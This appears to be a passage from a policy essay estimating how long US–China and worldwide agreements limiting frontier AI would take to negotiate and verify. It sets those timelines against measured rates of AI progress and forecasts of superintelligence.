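Governments' willingness to agree matters more than anything the negotiators control, and a crisis is the fastest way to change it. Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that American–Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing substantial until the Cuban missile crisis, and that China has never been through anything similar. It adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and blame Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. If so, China could take longer to become willing. But China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, after finishing its own tests, so the scepticism gives way when a treaty requires China to give up little. A crisis would shorten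 the drafting much less if the agreement needed inspectors, as Kennedy and Khrushchev found.

Among the things that negotiators do control, the depth of verification probably matters most. Drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention took over four years longer than drafting the Biological Weapons Convention once the rivals had accepted the basic approach. AI inspections would also need equipment. Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to design and put into use:

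| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | Under 1 year |
| Jointly monitored gates and perimeters at data centres | Under 2 years |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer distant servers | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-resistant guards beside the chips | 2–5 years |

They assumed urgency like the American government's after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and call their assumptions very optimistic. If work began when the talks did, a registry and monitored gates could be ready by the time a treaty relying on them was signed. A treaty that relied on guards might be signed before the guards existed. Governments could save most of this time by starting the engineering before they agree on a limit.

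*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which describes Plan A, is more hopeful. It says that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare, which would keep the list of sites short. But researchers outside government have so far identified the buildings for only about 15% of frontier chips, so inspectors would depend heavily on honest declarations in the first year.

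Finke assumes that China and the NATO members would sign, which makes 33 states. Moser and Rose's estimate for trade talks implies that 33 separate parties would need about six times as long as two. A three-year negotiation would then take eighteen years, which is hard to believe, since 130 states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention after five and a half years of drafting. The length of talks depends more on which states hold out independently than on how many sign. Britain added almost nothing to the length of the 1963 test-ban talks because it was ready to accept what the superpowers agreed. Guest thought the most promising format was for the United States and its allies to settle their position informally first and then negotiate with China. This would keep the talks close to bilateral, although the allies' own discussions would take some time.

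An agreement's legal form mainly affects how long the process takes after signature. Avoiding the Senate would save less time for a limit with inspections, because Congress would probably have to pass a law either way. A fixed term should also save some drafting time. Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. He recommends that an AI agreement run for a set period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. Delegates would then not have to settle those conditions, the hardest scientific question, before signing.

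Finke also recommends that any party be able to withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A limit that took four years to set up could therefore end in four months, but such a clause may be necessary to get two suspicious governments to sign.

### Against the pace of AI

The talks would have to keep up with a fast-moving technology. One common measure of AI progress is the longest task that models can reliably complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimates that this length doubles every 4.2 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Doubling every four months would multiply the length by about 4,000 over four years. METR, which runs the tests behind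 this measure, found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would multiply it by about 116 over the same period. Neither trend can be relied on to last that long, but even the slower one would make the models at the end of the talks very different from those at the start.

If both governments began serious work in January 2027, with no further waiting, the estimates would give these dates:

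| Agreement | In operation | Doublings of task length by then, at four months each |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Spring 2027 to early 2028 | 1–3 |
| Incident channel with agreed terms | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | 1–5 |
| Interim freeze | Autumn 2027 to early 2030 | 2–9 |
| Binding American–Chinese limit | Early 2030 to mid-2035 | 9–25 |
| Worldwide convention | Mid-2033 to early 2039 | 19–36 |

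Whether that is soon enough depends on when dangerous systems arrive, and forecasters disagree by decades. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not acted. In July 2026 Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records. Both dates use a demanding definition, under which AI outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and assume that such AI arrives before 2100.

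Before 2030, the two governments could complete a declaration, a working incident channel and probably an interim freeze. They could put a binding limit into operation by then only if every step went as fast as it ever has between rivals. Metaculus's 9% chance of a limit before 2029 seems about right, because two years is less than either SALT I or the INF Treaty took to draft. A limit could be in operation before late 2032 if talks began within about two years and took four years, the most likely length, but a worldwide convention could not. If the experts who expect 2050 are right, even the slowest estimate leaves more than ten years for waiting.

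The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain from a slowdown would help the binding American–Chinese limit most. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the slowdown would move it to 2031 or 2032, about when a limit negotiated from January 2027 would most likely come into operation. The extra time would do little for a worldwide convention. All this assumes that governments keep negotiating during the slowdown, and the nuclear test moratoria show that they may not.

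If the American–Chinese limit were signed first and the worldwide convention later, inspections under the two agreements would start an estimated three and a half years or so apart. Scher and colleagues guessed that a deal between the two countries alone would hold for a couple of years before another developer caught up, so controls on chip exports would have to cover the remaining time.

An interim freeze has a similar problem. Drafting a binding limit would take at least thirty months, but the pause in Gan's example stops being worthwhile for both countries after about month 19. If both countries also did extra safety research that the other could verify, the pause would last until about month 25, which is still too short. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to about month 32, two months longer than the fastest drafting estimate. The figures are only illustrative, but they suggest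 that an AI freeze would need either cheap monitoring or a draft treaty ready before it began.
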